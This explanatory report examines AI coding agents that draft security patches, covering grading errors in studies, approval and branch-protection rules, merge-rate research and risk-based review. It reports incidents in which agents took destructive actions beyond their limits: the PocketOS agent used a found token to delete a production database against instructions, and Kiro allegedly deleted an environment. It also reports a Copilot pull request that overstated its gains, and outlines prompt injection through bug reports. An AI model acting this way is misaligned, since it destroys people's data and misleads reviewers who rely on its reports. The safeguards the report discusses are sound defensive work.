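The graders also had only the Linux maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail as a reference, and it contained an off-by-one error (a count or limit wrong by one) that the maintainers corrected in their next change. According to flyingpenguin, 248 AI patches repeated the error and the graders caught 24. Adding the other 224 would raise the share of patches with a new flaw from 4.5 to about 8 per cent. Similarly, many Chrome patches moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders often marked them as clean. These two errors make the models look better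 than they were, though other grading errors may have had the opposite effect.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper's "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. She also criticises the paper for overlooking earlier research.

The small number of vulnerabilities limits what the result shows even more than the grading does. The 6,080 patches are repeated attempts at six vulnerabilities, and 1Password says the results varied considerably between them. If the patches were independent samples, the margin of error around 26 per cent would be about 1 percentage point, but the choice of vulnerabilities could change the average by much more. For example, if models wrote clean patches 90 per cent of the time for one flaw and 13 per cent of the time for each of the other five, the average would be 26 per cent.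 Replacing the easy flaw with another hard one would cut it to 13 per cent, however many patches the researchers generated.

The six were also harder than usual by design, and many prompts contained deliberate errors. Le and colleagues point out that the Northwestern bugs probably came from better-maintained projects and were easier to reproduce. These differences may explain much of the gap between 26 and 61 per cent. Neither figure is a good estimate for alerts in an ordinary company's backlog.

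1Password's study does not show whether people would have done better, because it had no human comparison group. The Linux maintainers' own first attempt to fix Copy Fail would have counted as a bad fix.

### Four kinds of bad fix

The failures in these studies fall into four main groups, and each needs a different test:

| Kind of failure | Example | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom suppressed | A Spring AI patch that blocks certain characters but keeps the unsafe code | An attack that uses other characters |
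| One path missed | The plexus-utils check that accepts `target_EVIL` | An attack by another route |
| Behaviour changed | The `range()` patch that rejects `'0'` | Legitimate inputs close to the malicious one |
| New flaw added | The off-by-one error in Copy Fail patches | Fuzzing, or a comparison with a known good fix |

The Spring AI flaw shows how a model can block an attack without fixing its cause. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, passed user input to a component that evaluates expressions and can run arbitrary commands. Both models often tried to fix this by escaping selected characters in the input so that the component would treat them as plain text, which can stop the attack in the proof of concept. According to 1Password, the correct fix replaces the component with a restricted one that can't run such commands, whatever the input contains.

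The models also "often addressed only a subset of vulnerable code paths", the researchers wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop. In the search-box example, an agent might repair the search page but leave the same mistake in the function that exports search results to a file. The proof of concept would no longer work, but the export function would still leak passwords.

New flaws are rarer in 1Password's figures, but Copy Fail suggests they may be undercounted. In an analysis of more than 20,000 software issues cited by Al-Maamari, language models introduced vulnerabilities at nearly nine times the rate of human developers. Most of those issues were ordinary bugs, so the ratio may not hold for security fixes.

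*SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing flaws that expose sensitive information, separately counts cases in which a system changed no code or wrote a patch that doesn't apply or build. These failures waste time but are otherwise harmless, because nobody could mistake them for a fix and the alert stays open.

Benchmarks can test for several kinds of harmful fix at once. For AutoPatchBench, Meta (2025) fuzzes each patched program to look for remaining crashes and compares its behaviour with that of the maintainers' version. A team fixing a new vulnerability has no finished fix to compare against, but it can still fuzz the patch, try variations on the attack and write its own tests for legitimate inputs that resemble the attack. In comments that 1Password published, Anthropic also recommends checking patches by running them as well as reading them, with experts making the final decision.

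### Newer models

Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are newer than any model in the Northwestern, 1Password and Java studies. Judging by the progress among older models, they would probably score higher on the same tests.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports tests of ten combinations of agents and models on 63 crashes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The best agents of early 2026 fixed about 45 of the crashes correctly, up from 33 with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 80 per cent of the patches were correct in substance. Part of the gain may come from training data, because the challenge took place in 2025 and its code is public.

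## What approval is and what makes it binding

A patch or a detection rule can pass every available test and still be wrong, so somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. An approval is a recorded decision, by someone entitled to make it, that a specific version of a change may proceed. For the search-box fix, a made-up record could look like this:

```
who        M. Osei, owner of the shop's search code
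version    pull request 418, commit 7c1e09
evidence   malicious search returns no rows; 212 tests pass
scope      merge into the main branch
```

A commit is a saved set of changes. Git, the usual version-control program, computes each commit's identifier from its contents, so changing a single character produces a different identifier. The approval record therefore refers to one exact text. Osei has agreed only to a merge, which doesn't authorize anyone to put the fix live.

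Approving code is separate from reading it. A reviewer can read every line and refuse, or click "Approve" without opening a file. Test results inform the decision but can't settle it. For example, the guard in PHP's `range()` passes the existing tests, but someone still has to decide whether its side effect is acceptable.

When a service deploys merged code automatically, approving a merge in effect approves the release, even if no one decided that it should. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product update from the cloud-hosting company Railway, mentions a switch that turns automatic deployment on or off for services connected to GitHub.

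The scope of an approval for a detection rule should include the action the rule takes. An analyst who approves a rule to raise alerts hasn't approved using it to disable accounts. If a colleague later attaches an automatic response in Sentinel, that response needs its own approval.

### What SLSA and NIST ask for

SLSA is an open specification for grading how well an organisation protects the software it produces. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for source code, from version control at Level 1 to two-person review at Level 4. At Level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, a line of the code's history with rules on how it can be changed. Reviewers must be able to see clearly what the change would do. Their approval covers only the final revision, and only one context, such as one branch of one repository.

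The limit on context matters for security fixes because teams often copy them to older releases. The search-box fix might be complete in the current version but miss a second search function with the same flaw in last year's version. SLSA requires the copied fix to have its own review, although it allows well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch.

GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira told Help Net Security that the Secure Software Development Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, instead emphasizes reducing vulnerabilities in released software, preventing them from recurring, and setting priorities by exploitation and impact. A team could follow SLSA's review rule and still release vulnerable programs, because two people can approve a bad patch. Counting vulnerabilities in released software would reveal the problem, but only after the release.

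### A new commit after approval

Suppose Osei approves commit 7c1e09, and a colleague then asks the agent for a clearer variable name. The agent pushes a second commit that renames the variable but also, in an attempt to clean up the query, changes it to the broken `'%?%'` version. If the old approval still counts, the team can merge code that Osei has never seen.

A repository can be set to cancel approvals whenever new commits arrive. GitHub's *About protected branches* recommends this setting to teams worried about "hijacked" pull requests, in which someone adds unapproved content to an approved request. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, warns that an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before a merge. A related GitHub setting requires someone other than the person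 who made the latest push to approve it.

A pull request can also change when nobody pushes to it. Its merge base is the most recent version of the code that it shares with the branch it will join. If the merge base shifts and brings in new changes, the approval no longer matches what the team is about to merge. In 2023, GitHub began cancelling approvals when this happens in repositories set to dismiss stale ones (GitHub, *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*, 2023). The same update stopped GitHub from combining approvals from separate pull requests, which had allowed merges into a protected branch without an approved pull request.

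Approval of a detection rule also needs to lapse when the rule is edited, because adding one exclusion can stop the rule from detecting what it was written to detect. But when an analyst edits a rule in Sentinel's wizard, there is no pull request whose approval could lapse.

### Approval by the person who asked for the fix

A developer who asks an agent for a fix and then approves it herself may also have told the agent what she thought was wrong. If she was mistaken and the agent followed her guess, as some models did in 1Password's tests, she is in a poor position to notice the mistake.

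GitHub restricts this for Copilot cloud agent, its general coding agent, which opens pull requests on request. One page of the documentation says that GitHub prevents the requester from approving the pull request. Another says that the requester can approve it, but the approval won't count towards the required number. Either way, someone else must approve if the repository requires approvals. If it requires none, the restriction has no effect, and Priya could merge the fix alone.

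SLSA's rule is somewhat stricter. It requires two different trusted persons, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. Since a trusted person must be human, the agent can't be one of the two. It's also unclear whether Priya's request counts, because she made it before the patch existed. A repository that requires two approvals avoids this question, because her request won't be one of them.

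### Approval by another AI system

Copilot cloud agent scans its own code with CodeQL and looks for exposed passwords and packages with known flaws. It also submits the code to Copilot code review, an AI feature that GitHub says produces comments and suggested changes. GitHub extends the automatic scans to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*).

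These checks give a human approver more evidence. Under SLSA's definitions, the checks can't replace the approver, but an organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, from the review rule. The organisation must define where the robot may act, and one person alone must not be able to influence its identity or code. A fix-writing agent fits this exemption poorly because a stranger who can't change its code might still influence its output through the text it reads.

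A company can still decide to release one model's patch based on another model's verdict. The human approval then applies to the policy, and the record should show who approved it and which changes it covers.

### One approval for 25 fixes

When a pull request contains 25 fixes, one approval covers all of them, however many the reviewer examined. Suppose each fix has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others:

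```
chance that all 25 are correct = 0.95^25 ≈ 28 per cent
```

If exactly one of 25 fixes is wrong and the reviewer reads five at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the wrong one is among them. But if all 25 are copies of the same edit, they will probably share any mistake. Reading one carefully then reveals most of what reading all 25 would, provided that the surrounding code is the same in each place.

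Oliveira says GitHub's campaigns group fixes together and let the customer set the pace. He advises security chiefs to check old findings and remove duplicates first, so that they don't just turn a backlog of alerts into a backlog of pull requests. He adds that every proposed fix should explain the risk it addresses and come with evidence that it removes the weakness without breaking expected behaviour. By that standard, a reviewer who approves 25 fixes with one click still needs evidence for each of them.

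### Settings that enforce approval

A policy that requires approval has little force if the repository will accept a merge without it. GitHub turns some of the relevant protections on for its agent, and leaves others to the team:

| Setting | What it prevents | With Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch with required approvals | A merge that only one person has agreed to | The team must set it up |
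| Named owners for sensitive files | Approval by someone who doesn't know the code | The team must set it up |
| Dismissal of stale approvals | A merge of code added after approval | The team must set it up |
| Separate identity for the agent | An agent acting under an employee's name | Built in |
| Ban on approving or merging by the agent | An agent accepting its own work | Built in |
| Ban on the requester's approval | One person both asking and approving | Built in, where the team requires approvals |
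| Held-back workflows | Unreviewed code running with access to secrets | On, but an administrator can turn it off |
| Approval before deployment | Merged code going live automatically | The team must set it up |

Approval depends on who is entitled to give it, so a repository can assign owners to files and require their approval for changes. For example, it can require the payments team to approve any change to payment code. The list of owners needs an owner too, or a change approved by someone else could remove the payments team from it. In a collection of detection rules, the blocking rules and shared exclusion lists are good candidates for named owners.

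Giving an agent its own identity keeps the record of who wrote and approved each change accurate. Copilot cloud agent signs its commits, names the requester as co-author and links each commit to its session log. An agent that uses Osei's login can do whatever Osei can, including approve Priya's pull request. If it did, the repository would show that two people had agreed to the change when only Priya had looked at it.

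By default, workflows (automated jobs such as running the tests) don't run on an agent's new code until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". This is a safeguard, because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, and the new code could copy them or change the repository when it runs. Clicking the button permits a test run, but doesn't mean the person has judged the fix to be good. The drawback of waiting is that the first person to look at the code has no test results yet.

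GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that requiring approval for these workflows slows down work. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to switch the requirement off. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A team could reduce that risk by running the agent's tests in a workflow that has no secrets and can't write to the repository.

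Approval rules can also change with the risk. GitLab's *Prepare your pipeline for AI-discovered zero-days* (2026) describes a hypothetical response to a newly published attack, in which an engineer tightens the rules so that the security team must approve every fix. GitLab's product records the policy that applied, the scan results and the approver for each AI-written fix, as it does for human-written changes.

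### The PocketOS deletion

All of these settings assume that the agent has to go through the repository. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 because its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, could bypass it. The agent deleted the data with a single call to Railway, the hosting company, as PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

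The agent had found an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. Crane says PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but that it carried full authority over Railway's programming interface. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the token had the broadest access level available. A narrower token could have limited the agent to one project, or to one environment within it.

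Railway's dashboard already had a kind of approval step. It shows users their pending changes, which take effect only when they press "deploy", and it delayed deletions by 48 hours. The API deleted storage immediately, so a token that worked there bypassed both protections. No rule about pull requests could have helped. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

The agent was also explicitly told not to do anything destructive, according to TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the software company Mondoo. An instruction in a prompt works only if the agent follows it, whereas a token without deletion rights can't be used to delete anything even if the agent ignores its instructions. The article argues that an agent assigned to a test environment should never receive credentials that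 work in production.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's newer service, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens limited to chosen projects. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, and the new service does nothing about an old token left on a laptop. An agent that writes fixes is especially likely to find such a token, since tracing a flaw often means reading configuration files, where developers tend to leave them.

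### The disputed Kiro outage

An AWS outage in December 2025 raises the same issue, though Amazon disputes that AI caused it. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* sets out both accounts. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change an AWS system. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption.

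Amazon blames user error, in this case a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon says the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage is "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that that event took place elsewhere in the company.

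The two sides disagree more about blame than about how the outage happened. Both describe someone with overly broad permissions, and Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Even if Amazon is right about the cause, the outage is a good argument for narrow permissions. Neither account shows whether an engineer working by hand would have deleted the environment.

Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it differently, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. But the request goes to the engineer using Kiro, so even if that engineer reads it carefully, no second person has agreed to the change.

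### Amazon's later approval rules

After several outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes Amazon's denial. In a later statement, Amazon again said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

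NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages*, which relies on Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a broader rule, a 90-day Amazon policy for about 335 critical retail systems. Under the policy, two people must review each change, and engineers must use a documentation and approval tool. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that an Amazon executive wanted "controlled friction" in such deployments.

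These reports are compatible with Amazon's denial if the policy applies to every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI. Such a rule is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to decide what counts as AI-assisted. A rule for AI-written code would not have covered the engineer who followed the bad advice. NDTV also reports that an outage on 5 March, which led to 6.3 million lost orders, followed a production change that had skipped the formal approval process.

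### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

A drafting agent has to read text that strangers wrote. Bug reports, issues and comments can contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Detection work is also exposed to it. ADÉ starts from a malicious email, and even a log can contain text an attacker chose, such as a file name.

GitHub filters some of this material. Its agent never receives comments from people without write access to the repository, and GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, before the agent sees a request. By default, automations that start the agent without a person also ignore events from people without write access. These filters can't catch everything. A maintainer might paste a stranger's bug report into a request, and the hidden-text filter wouldn't remove instructions written in visible text.

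Teams should therefore assume that a hostile instruction will sometimes get through, and limit what the agent could do in response. GitHub lets the agent push to only one branch and restricts its internet access, which makes it harder to send secrets out. For automations, the team chooses which tools the agent can use. If an agent can only propose changes on its own branch, a person still has to accept them, whereas an agent with a production token can do damage before anyone has a chance to review the change.

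### Who answers for a bad patch

An approval records who made a decision, but several people and companies may share responsibility for the result. Help Net Security asked Oliveira who is responsible when an AI patch closes one flaw and opens another: the developer who merged it, the security team that switched the feature on, or GitHub. He answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide what to merge, as they would with any other change.

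That answer leaves most of the practical burden with the customer. Oliveira describes how GitHub tests its fixes against real vulnerabilities, but he doesn't say what GitHub owes a customer when a fix is bad. If the search-box patch misses the export function and passwords leak, the shop has to deal with the leak and tell its own customers, whatever responsibility GitHub accepts for the quality of the draft.

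Within the shop, responsibility should follow what each person could control. Osei can be held responsible for approving the patch on the evidence available, and for not asking whether the export function had the same flaw. Whoever set up the agent is responsible for its permissions and the credentials it can reach. PocketOS and Railway shared that kind of responsibility. PocketOS, the customer, left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the right level of access obvious.

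## How well reviewers catch bad changes, and which changes can merge without them

Requiring approval helps only if reviewers can tell good changes from bad ones. Public repositories record which AI-written changes people accepted, how long each decision took and sometimes why people rejected a change, but rarely whether the decision was right.

### Merge rates for AI-written security changes

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories, mostly in mid-2025. The researchers searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and kept the 1,293 whose main purpose was security. Of the 1,130 that had closed, 695 (61.5 per cent) were merged, compared with 77.3 per cent of the agents' other pull requests.

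| Agent | Security pull requests merged, as a share of those closed | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 4 minutes |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 5.1 hours |
| Devin | 52.1% | 23.8 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 49.6% | 18.3 hours |

Fixes for specific vulnerabilities merged least often, at 53.9 per cent, compared with 64.6 per cent for new security features, 65.7 per cent for dependency updates and 70.1 per cent for configuration changes. Among languages with more than 50 security pull requests, the merge rate ranged from 51.2 per cent in Rust to 68.3 per cent in Python. It was 56.5 per cent in TypeScript, the most common language.

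Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers examine security changes more strictly, but most of the gap in merge rates between security and other changes disappears when they compare pull requests with descriptions of similar length. With descriptions of up to 69 words, about 86 per cent of security changes merged, compared with 84 per cent of the others. With longer descriptions, 53.4 per cent of security changes merged, compared with 60.2 per cent of the others. Three quarters of the security changes had long descriptions, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. A long description probably indicates a larger or harder change, so reviewers may have been reacting more to size or difficulty than to whether the change concerned security.

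Security pull requests written by people in 198 of the same repositories merged 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for the agents' pull requests, but this comparison doesn't adjust for length. The human-written ones took longer to close, with a median of 7 hours against 3.9, so the timing doesn't suggest that reviewers looked harder at AI-written changes.

Some of the differences between agents may come from who merges their changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 AI-written performance fixes, changes meant to make a program faster or less wasteful. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code opened these pull requests from the account of the person running the agent. For each of these three agents, that same person did more than 80 per cent of the merges. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to merge their changes. If the security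 pull requests followed the same pattern, Codex's four-minute median may often mean that a developer asked for a fix, glanced at it and merged it.

### Why people turn changes down

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) applied a different filter to the same collection and found 675 security pull requests. They read the discussion of all 219 that had closed without merging. Nobody gave a reason for 38.8 per cent of these, and another 12.3 per cent closed after inactivity, often automatically. The most common technical reason, at 10.5 per cent, was that the change introduced bugs or broke something other programs relied on. Poor design accounted for 5.9 per cent, failed or missing tests for 4.1 per cent, formatting for 3.7 per cent and distrust of AI-written code for only 1.8 per cent.

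None of the 14 categories covers a fix that leaves the vulnerability open, although this is one of the most common faults that tests find in AI-written patches. Some of the unexplained refusals may have been for this reason. Reviewers may also have rarely noticed the fault.

The evidence is clearer for bug fixes in general. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 326 AI-written bug fixes that had closed without merging. The most common reason, at 22.1 per cent, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18.1 per cent and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3 per cent. Adding failed builds and deployments brings the technical reasons to 39 per cent. Most of the fixes were therefore rejected mainly for other reasons, and some of the rejected fixes may have been good.

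Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a code scanner, on each repository before and after the change. In 104 of the 675 security pull requests, the changed code had at least one new finding. Their breakdown by outcome implies that 51 of the 354 merged changes (14 per cent) and 29 of the 219 refused ones (13 per cent) had new findings. If reviewers were reliably stopping the weaknesses that Semgrep detects, the rate would be lower among the merged changes. But Semgrep raises false alarms, and reviewers may have judged some findings harmless. The largest group, 36 per cent of all findings, concerned text-matching patterns that can run very slowly on certain inputs.

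### Acceptance follows past habit

Among the 1,105 performance fixes that had closed, 57 per cent merged. Qi and colleagues looked for what separated them from the rest, and the repository's past treatment of AI-written changes turned out to matter most. For each fix, they calculated what share of the repository's earlier agent pull requests had merged before the new one opened:

| Earlier agent pull requests merged | Performance fixes accepted |
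|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 33% |
| 40% to 91% | 57% |
| More than 91% | 84% |

Acceptance was also higher where the repository had already merged many of the agent's pull requests. It was 37 per cent where the repository had no earlier pull requests from the agent, and 70 per cent where it had merged at least 20. After the researchers accounted for the agent, the kind of inefficiency, the presence of tests and an attached speed measurement made no detectable difference to acceptance.

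Deleted lines did make up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (26 per cent) than in refused ones (15 per cent), which suggests that maintainers prefer changes that replace code to changes that add more of it. The researchers also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes without the outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one refused fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, so the content of a fix has some influence that the other measurements missed.

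The study can't show that habit causes maintainers to accept changes, because those who merge nearly everything may be careless or may give agents only suitable tasks. Rabbi and colleagues found a similar association for security changes, which were more likely to merge in repositories with high past merge rates and when the requester had a good record. After adjusting for the other factors, security pull requests that included test code had about half the odds of merging, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers favor changes supported by evidence.

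### Why a merge doesn't show that a fix works

Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes to see whether the programs got faster. Eighteen produced the claimed speedup, three produced a smaller one, and nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The researchers chose fixes they could rebuild and time, so the proportions may not hold for all merged fixes.

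The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to store calculated data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it. But the new code never records which audio the stored data belongs to, so its check fails and the program repeats the calculation.

Reviewers also sometimes reject fixes that work. Of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers managed to rerun, six delivered the claimed improvement in a shorter test. Security fixes are harder to judge than speed improvements, which a timer can confirm, because blocking one attack doesn't prove that a fix blocks the others.

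An agent's merge rate therefore depends on the quality of its code, the difficulty of its tasks, the habits of the maintainers whose repositories it works in, and whether its users merge their own pull requests. The gap between Codex's merge rate of 86.6 per cent and Copilot's 49.6 per cent is poor evidence that Codex writes better security fixes.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Measuring how well people check AI-written code requires tasks with known correct answers. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) summarises several such experiments on over-reliance, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues tested 47 people. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their code as more secure. Serafini and colleagues (2025) gave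 76 people a version of ChatGPT they had manipulated to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure algorithm. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on it.

Other results are more favourable. *Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023) found only marginal differences in security among 58 people working on one task. In a test with 25 people, Asare and colleagues (2024) found that Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. Professionals can also be critical. When Steenhoek and colleagues (2025) watched 17 developers use an AI tool on their own companies' code, only 25 per cent of its fixes were useful without significant problems.

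Biolo and colleagues designed an experiment on repairing vulnerabilities. Each participant repairs four faulty Python programs, two with an AI assistant and two without, and can run a set of tests as often as they like. After each submission, hidden security tests try other attacks on the same flaw. The researchers call a patch a "fake fix" if it passes the visible functional tests but fails a security test. They expect AI assistance to make repairs faster but fake fixes more common.

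Their pilot study, with eight doctoral students and the small model GPT-4o-mini, had the opposite result on fake fixes. Participants submitted 16 repairs under each condition. Eight of the AI-assisted repairs were secure, compared with seven of the manual ones, and the only two fake fixes were manual. Average time fell from 15.6 to 13.8 minutes with the assistant. These differences are too small to support either view. If the assistant had no effect on fake fixes, both would still be manual about a quarter of the time by chance. Participants said they trusted the assistant's output with little verification because they didn't understand the vulnerabilities well. The main study is designed for 60 freelance developers.

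Most of these experiments measure people writing code with an assistant, which is a different task from reviewing a finished pull request. None of the results gives the share of bad security fixes that a reviewer would stop, so any calculation about review has to use an assumed figure.

### What review costs and what it catches

An interviewer for Help Net Security asked GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira what a company should do if an agent opened 2,000 pull requests overnight. The number is hypothetical, but it is useful for working out the load. Assume that a proper review takes 20 minutes:

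```
2,000 × 20 minutes = 40,000 minutes ≈ 667 hours
```

That is about 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. Ten developers who each spent an hour a day on it would need 67 working days.

Now assume that 33 of every 100 fixes are bad, and that reviewers stop 70 per cent of the bad ones and accept all the good ones:

```
good fixes merged     = 67
bad fixes merged      = 33 × 0.30 = 9.9
bad share of merges   = 9.9 / (67 + 9.9) ≈ 13 per cent
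```

The 33 comes from Le and colleagues' test of Opus 4.7, in which about a third of the patches that stopped the known attack failed the maintainers' tests. The 70 per cent is a guess. Reviewers also refuse some good fixes. If they refused one in five, the bad share would rise to 16 per cent, and 13 vulnerabilities with a working fix would stay open. The result depends heavily on both the quality of the drafts and the skill of the reviewers:

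| Share of bad fixes that reviewers stop | Bad share of merges if 33 in 100 drafts are bad | Bad share of merges if 5 in 100 drafts are bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6% |
| 70% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 0.5% |

Reviewing the 2,000 pull requests would take 667 hours, stop 462 bad fixes and miss 198. That is about an hour and a half of review for each bad fix stopped. If only 5 in 100 drafts were bad, the same 667 hours would stop 70, at nine and a half hours each. Whether the time is well spent depends on how much damage a bad change could do, so some teams want to let certain changes merge without individual review.

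### The argument for automatic merging

The case for merging some changes without individual approval has four premises:

1. Attackers can exploit a newly revealed flaw within hours.
2. Reviewers don't have time to examine every change promptly.
3. Some changes can do little harm and are easy to reverse.
4. Automated tests can identify those changes before they merge.

If all four premises hold, waiting for a person to approve a low-risk change does more harm than good. Each is partly true, but weaker than it first appears.

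The evidence for fast attacks includes a test on Drupal, a system for running websites. In May 2026, Drupal announced that it would release a critical security fix, and researchers at Miggo Security set Claude Code to watch the public code. When the patch appeared, the agent used it to identify the flaw, rebuilt the vulnerable version and helped write a working attack. This took 51 minutes, according to an SC Media column by Miggo's co-founder Itai Goldman, who estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

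A security company prepared this test, and a researcher had to help when the agent got stuck. But real attackers can read the same announcement and prepare in the same way. A more serious objection is that Drupal's operators needed to install a fix that Drupal's developers had already published. The case is a good argument for deploying such fixes quickly. It is a much weaker argument for speed when an agent drafts a fix for a company's private code, because attackers have no published patch to study. In an open-source project, a fast merge also reveals the flaw sooner.

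Companies can reduce the shortage of reviewers without giving up review. Oliveira recommends ranking old findings by evidence of exploitation, whether an attacker can reach the flaw in the running application, and the importance of the affected system. If 600 of the 2,000 pull requests were duplicates or already fixed, removing them would save 200 hours. The other 1,400 would still take 467 hours, and reviewers with a queue that long may approve changes without reading them. In Qi and colleagues' study, 209 performance fixes were merged within an hour by the person who had opened them, and 97 per cent of these had no written comments. Requiring approval may therefore not ensure that anyone reviews the change.

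Some changes can do little harm, but size is a poor guide to risk. One word can turn an alerting rule into a blocking one, and one extra exclusion can hide an intruder. Restoring the old version doesn't always undo the damage, since it can't make leaked passwords secret again. Supporters of automatic merging can answer that a team should classify a change by the worst it could do, whatever its size. A rule that can only raise alerts would still qualify for automatic merging.

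The fourth premise is the weakest. Many of Opus 4.7's apparent fixes were bad, so passing the available tests doesn't by itself make a fix low-risk. The pull request's title and description don't help much either. Siddiq and colleagues trained several models to predict from that text which security changes people would refuse. The most accurate was right 71 per cent of the time, while guessing "merged" every time would have been right 62 per cent of the time. An agent acting on hostile instructions could also describe a dangerous change as routine.

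A team can avoid some of these problems by sorting changes by facts the agent can't alter, such as which files changed, what action a rule takes and which company published a package. The team should count only tests that the agent didn't write and can't edit. This works well for narrow, repetitive changes but poorly for a new fix in complicated code.

Even if every premise were true, they would mostly apply to different changes. The flaws that attackers exploit within hours tend to be serious, and fixes for them are rarely low-risk. Automatic merging helps with these urgent fixes mainly by freeing reviewers from routine work, and that is no reason to skip reviewing the fixes themselves.

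### The case for a person on every change

Supporters of universal review can point to problems that tests don't detect. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, Copilot proposed storing some frequently used data in a graphics program. A reviewer asked how much time this would save, and Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The pull request was closed a few hours later. Even if the code had passed every test, merging it would have added 83 lines to maintain for little benefit.

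A reviewer can also stop a mistake from being repeated. If an agent misunderstands one kind of flaw, automatic merging could put the same bad fix into 500 places overnight, whereas a reviewer who noticed the problem in the tenth copy might block the rest. Any route that avoids review would also attract attackers, who would try to make a malicious change look routine. Exemptions from review tend to expand, because each one saves time immediately, while any harm it causes may appear months later.

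Review also spreads knowledge, provided someone reads the explanations that accompany suggested fixes. When asked whether junior developers would lose their skills, Oliveira replied that they learn from these explanations, and that several customers reported introducing fewer similar vulnerabilities over time.

The main weakness of universal review is that it leaves less time for each risky change. A team with 300 hours to review 2,000 pull requests can spend nine minutes on each, but if it reviewed only the 900 riskiest, it could spend 20. Universal review is the better choice for a team whose agents open ten pull requests a week, because exempting some would save very little time. It is harder to defend when the team can review everything only by skimming.

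### Sorting changes by risk

A middle course is to decide in advance how much review each kind of change needs. Three properties matter:

- **Reach** is the number of people and systems that a bad version could affect, and what data it could expose.
- **Reversibility** is how much of the harm would end if the team restored the old version.
- **Test strength** is how likely an independent test is to fail if the change is wrong.

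A change should merge automatically only if it does well on all three. Otherwise it needs approval from the owner of the code or rule, or from two people if a mistake would affect a large part of the organisation. Five examples show how this could work:

| Change | Reach | Reversibility | Test strength | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule that only raises alerts | Analysts' queue | High: switching it off ends the noise | Good: past logs and a simulated attack | Automatic, with audits |
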